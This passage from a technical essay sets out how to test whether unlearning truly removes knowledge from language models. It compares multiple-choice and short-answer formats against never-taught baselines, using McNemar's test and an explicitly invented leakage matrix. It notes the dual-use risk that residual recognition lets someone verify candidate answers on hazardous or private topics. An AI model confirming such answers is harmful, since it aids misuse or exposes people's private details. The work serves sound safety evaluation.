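Whether a remaining ability to recognise answers matters depends on what someone could do with it. A person who already has some candidate answers can use the model to check them, even if it writes none itself. Suppose a project involves five decisions with four plausible choices each. Guessing would get all five right about once in a thousand attempts. The chance rises to about 1% with a model that was never taught the material and picks correctly 40% of the time, and to about 17% with a model that picks correctly 70% of the time.

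The right choice has to be on the list, which seriously limits a novice. An expert would find the list easier to make, and a novice could get candidates from a textbook or another model.

In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, recognition improved accuracy much more when the researchers made sure the right answer was among the candidates than when the model generated them all. Greedy answers were right for 21.2% of the questions. Using the probe to choose among the model's own samples raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer to any list that lacked it, accuracy rose to 32.0%. An ordinary user can't read a model's activations, so asking the model to check an answer would probably help less than the probe did.

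Even a yes/no answer about private information can do harm. If an employer suspects that an applicant has an illness, a reliable "yes" from the model confirms it. Recognition hardly matters for copyrighted text, because a reader who asks which of four sentences comes next in a novel must already have the sentence.

### A test that would separate the explanations

A better test would cover the same facts in every format and compare the unlearned model with both the original and a model that was never taught those facts. Invented facts are the most practical choice, because a model released before someone wrote them can't have learned them. For real knowledge, evaluators can use models trained on filtered data, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

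Each fact has to be one that the original model knew. Calderon and colleagues' rule would work here: sample eight replies to a question, and count it as answered correctly if more than half of the gradable ones are right. The evaluator should choose the facts using one batch of replies and measure the original model's score on a new batch. Some facts will be chosen because the model got them right by luck, and it would do worse on these the second time even without unlearning.

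The questions also have to work with and without options. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* describes a simple conversion that deletes the options, leaves the question unchanged, and replaces the correct letter with the wording of the correct option. The paper used this conversion for the earlier turns of a conversation and kept the final test question as multiple choice. For the question about Ellison's father, the reference answer changes from "B" to "lighthouse keeper".

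The conversion fails when a question depends on its options. Feng and colleagues quote a WMDP biology question that asks which animal "the study" used to assess chronic renal insufficiency, with pigs, goats, rats and mice as options. Without the options, nobody could identify the study, and several animals could be right.

Calderon and colleagues avoided the problem by writing the short-answer question first and checking with a web search that it had only one answer. They then added three wrong options of the same type. If any question about a fact failed their checks, they dropped the fact from every format, so all the formats covered the same facts.

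With the questions ready, the evaluator can choose comparisons that differ in one respect at a time.

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Naming the letter against copying out the option's words | If copying is worse, unlearning may have suppressed the words |
| Letter scoring against the reply the model writes to the same prompt | If the written reply is worse, look for refusals or broken text |
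| Options with the question against options alone | If the scores are similar, the model is relying on item shortcuts |
| Original order of the options against shuffled orders | If the model keeps choosing one letter, its score says little about its knowledge |
| Unlearned model against never-taught model | If the unlearned model does better, guessing alone can't explain its score |

Every question should start a new conversation. In the multi-turn study, Llama scored 55.2% on MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge, after unlearning with RMU. When five questions from the WMDP biology set came first, it scored 23.0% on the same MMLU questions. An evaluator who asked all the questions in one conversation could mistake this breakdown for forgetting.

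Feng and colleagues recommend presenting the results in a cross-format leakage matrix, a table of how much forgotten information a model reveals in each format. The invented example below has only two formats but includes the original and never-taught models. It gives the number of correct answers for 200 facts.

| Model | Multiple choice | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 190 | 180 |
| Unlearned | 100 | 40 |
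| Never taught | 80 | 4 |

The unlearned model passes the recognition test on half of the 200 facts and the generation test on only a fifth. Because both tests cover the same facts, the evaluator can pair the two scores for each fact.

| Unlearned model | Short answer right | Short answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice right | 30 | 70 |
| Multiple choice wrong | 10 | 90 |

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results of this kind, uses only the facts on which the two formats disagree. If neither format were easier, these 80 facts should split about evenly. With $b$ facts going one way and $c$ the other, the test computes

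$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(70-10)^2}{70+10}=45$$

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the difference between the formats is clearly real.

The gap between multiple-choice and short-answer accuracy isn't yet evidence of hidden knowledge, because multiple choice is easier to guess. If the never-taught model gets 77 facts right only in multiple choice and one right only as a short answer, its test statistic is $76^2/78$, or about 74, which is even higher than the unlearned model's. Comparing the gap with the original model's doesn't solve this problem by itself, because the gap grows from 5 percentage points before unlearning to 30 afterwards, and complete removal would have widened it to 38.

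A more useful comparison pairs the unlearned model with the never-taught one, separately for each format.

| Format | Only the unlearned model right | Only the never-taught model right | McNemar's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 50 | 30 | 5.0 |
| Short answer | 38 | 2 | 32.4 |

Both values are above 3.84, so the unlearned model still has some of the knowledge. The evidence from the short answers is much stronger, even though the model got fewer of them right, because a model without that knowledge would hardly ever produce the correct answers.

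The evaluator can also estimate how much knowledge is left. In each format, this is the unlearned model's lead over the never-taught model, divided by the original model's lead:

$$\frac{100-80}{190-80}\approx 18\% \qquad\qquad \frac{40-4}{180-4}\approx 20\%$$

Both formats give an estimate of about a fifth for the knowledge that remains, although their raw scores differ greatly. The multiple-choice estimate is less precise because guessing adds noise. Its 95% range is roughly 2% to 34%, compared with 14% to 27% for short answers. These ranges account for sampling error in the paired results but treat the original model's scores as exact.

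The evaluator should retest the ten facts that the unlearned model wrote correctly but failed to choose, putting the options in several orders and sampling the short answer repeatedly. If the model keeps writing the right answers and choosing the wrong options, while the never-taught model does neither, the multiple-choice test has missed knowledge that a user could obtain just by asking.
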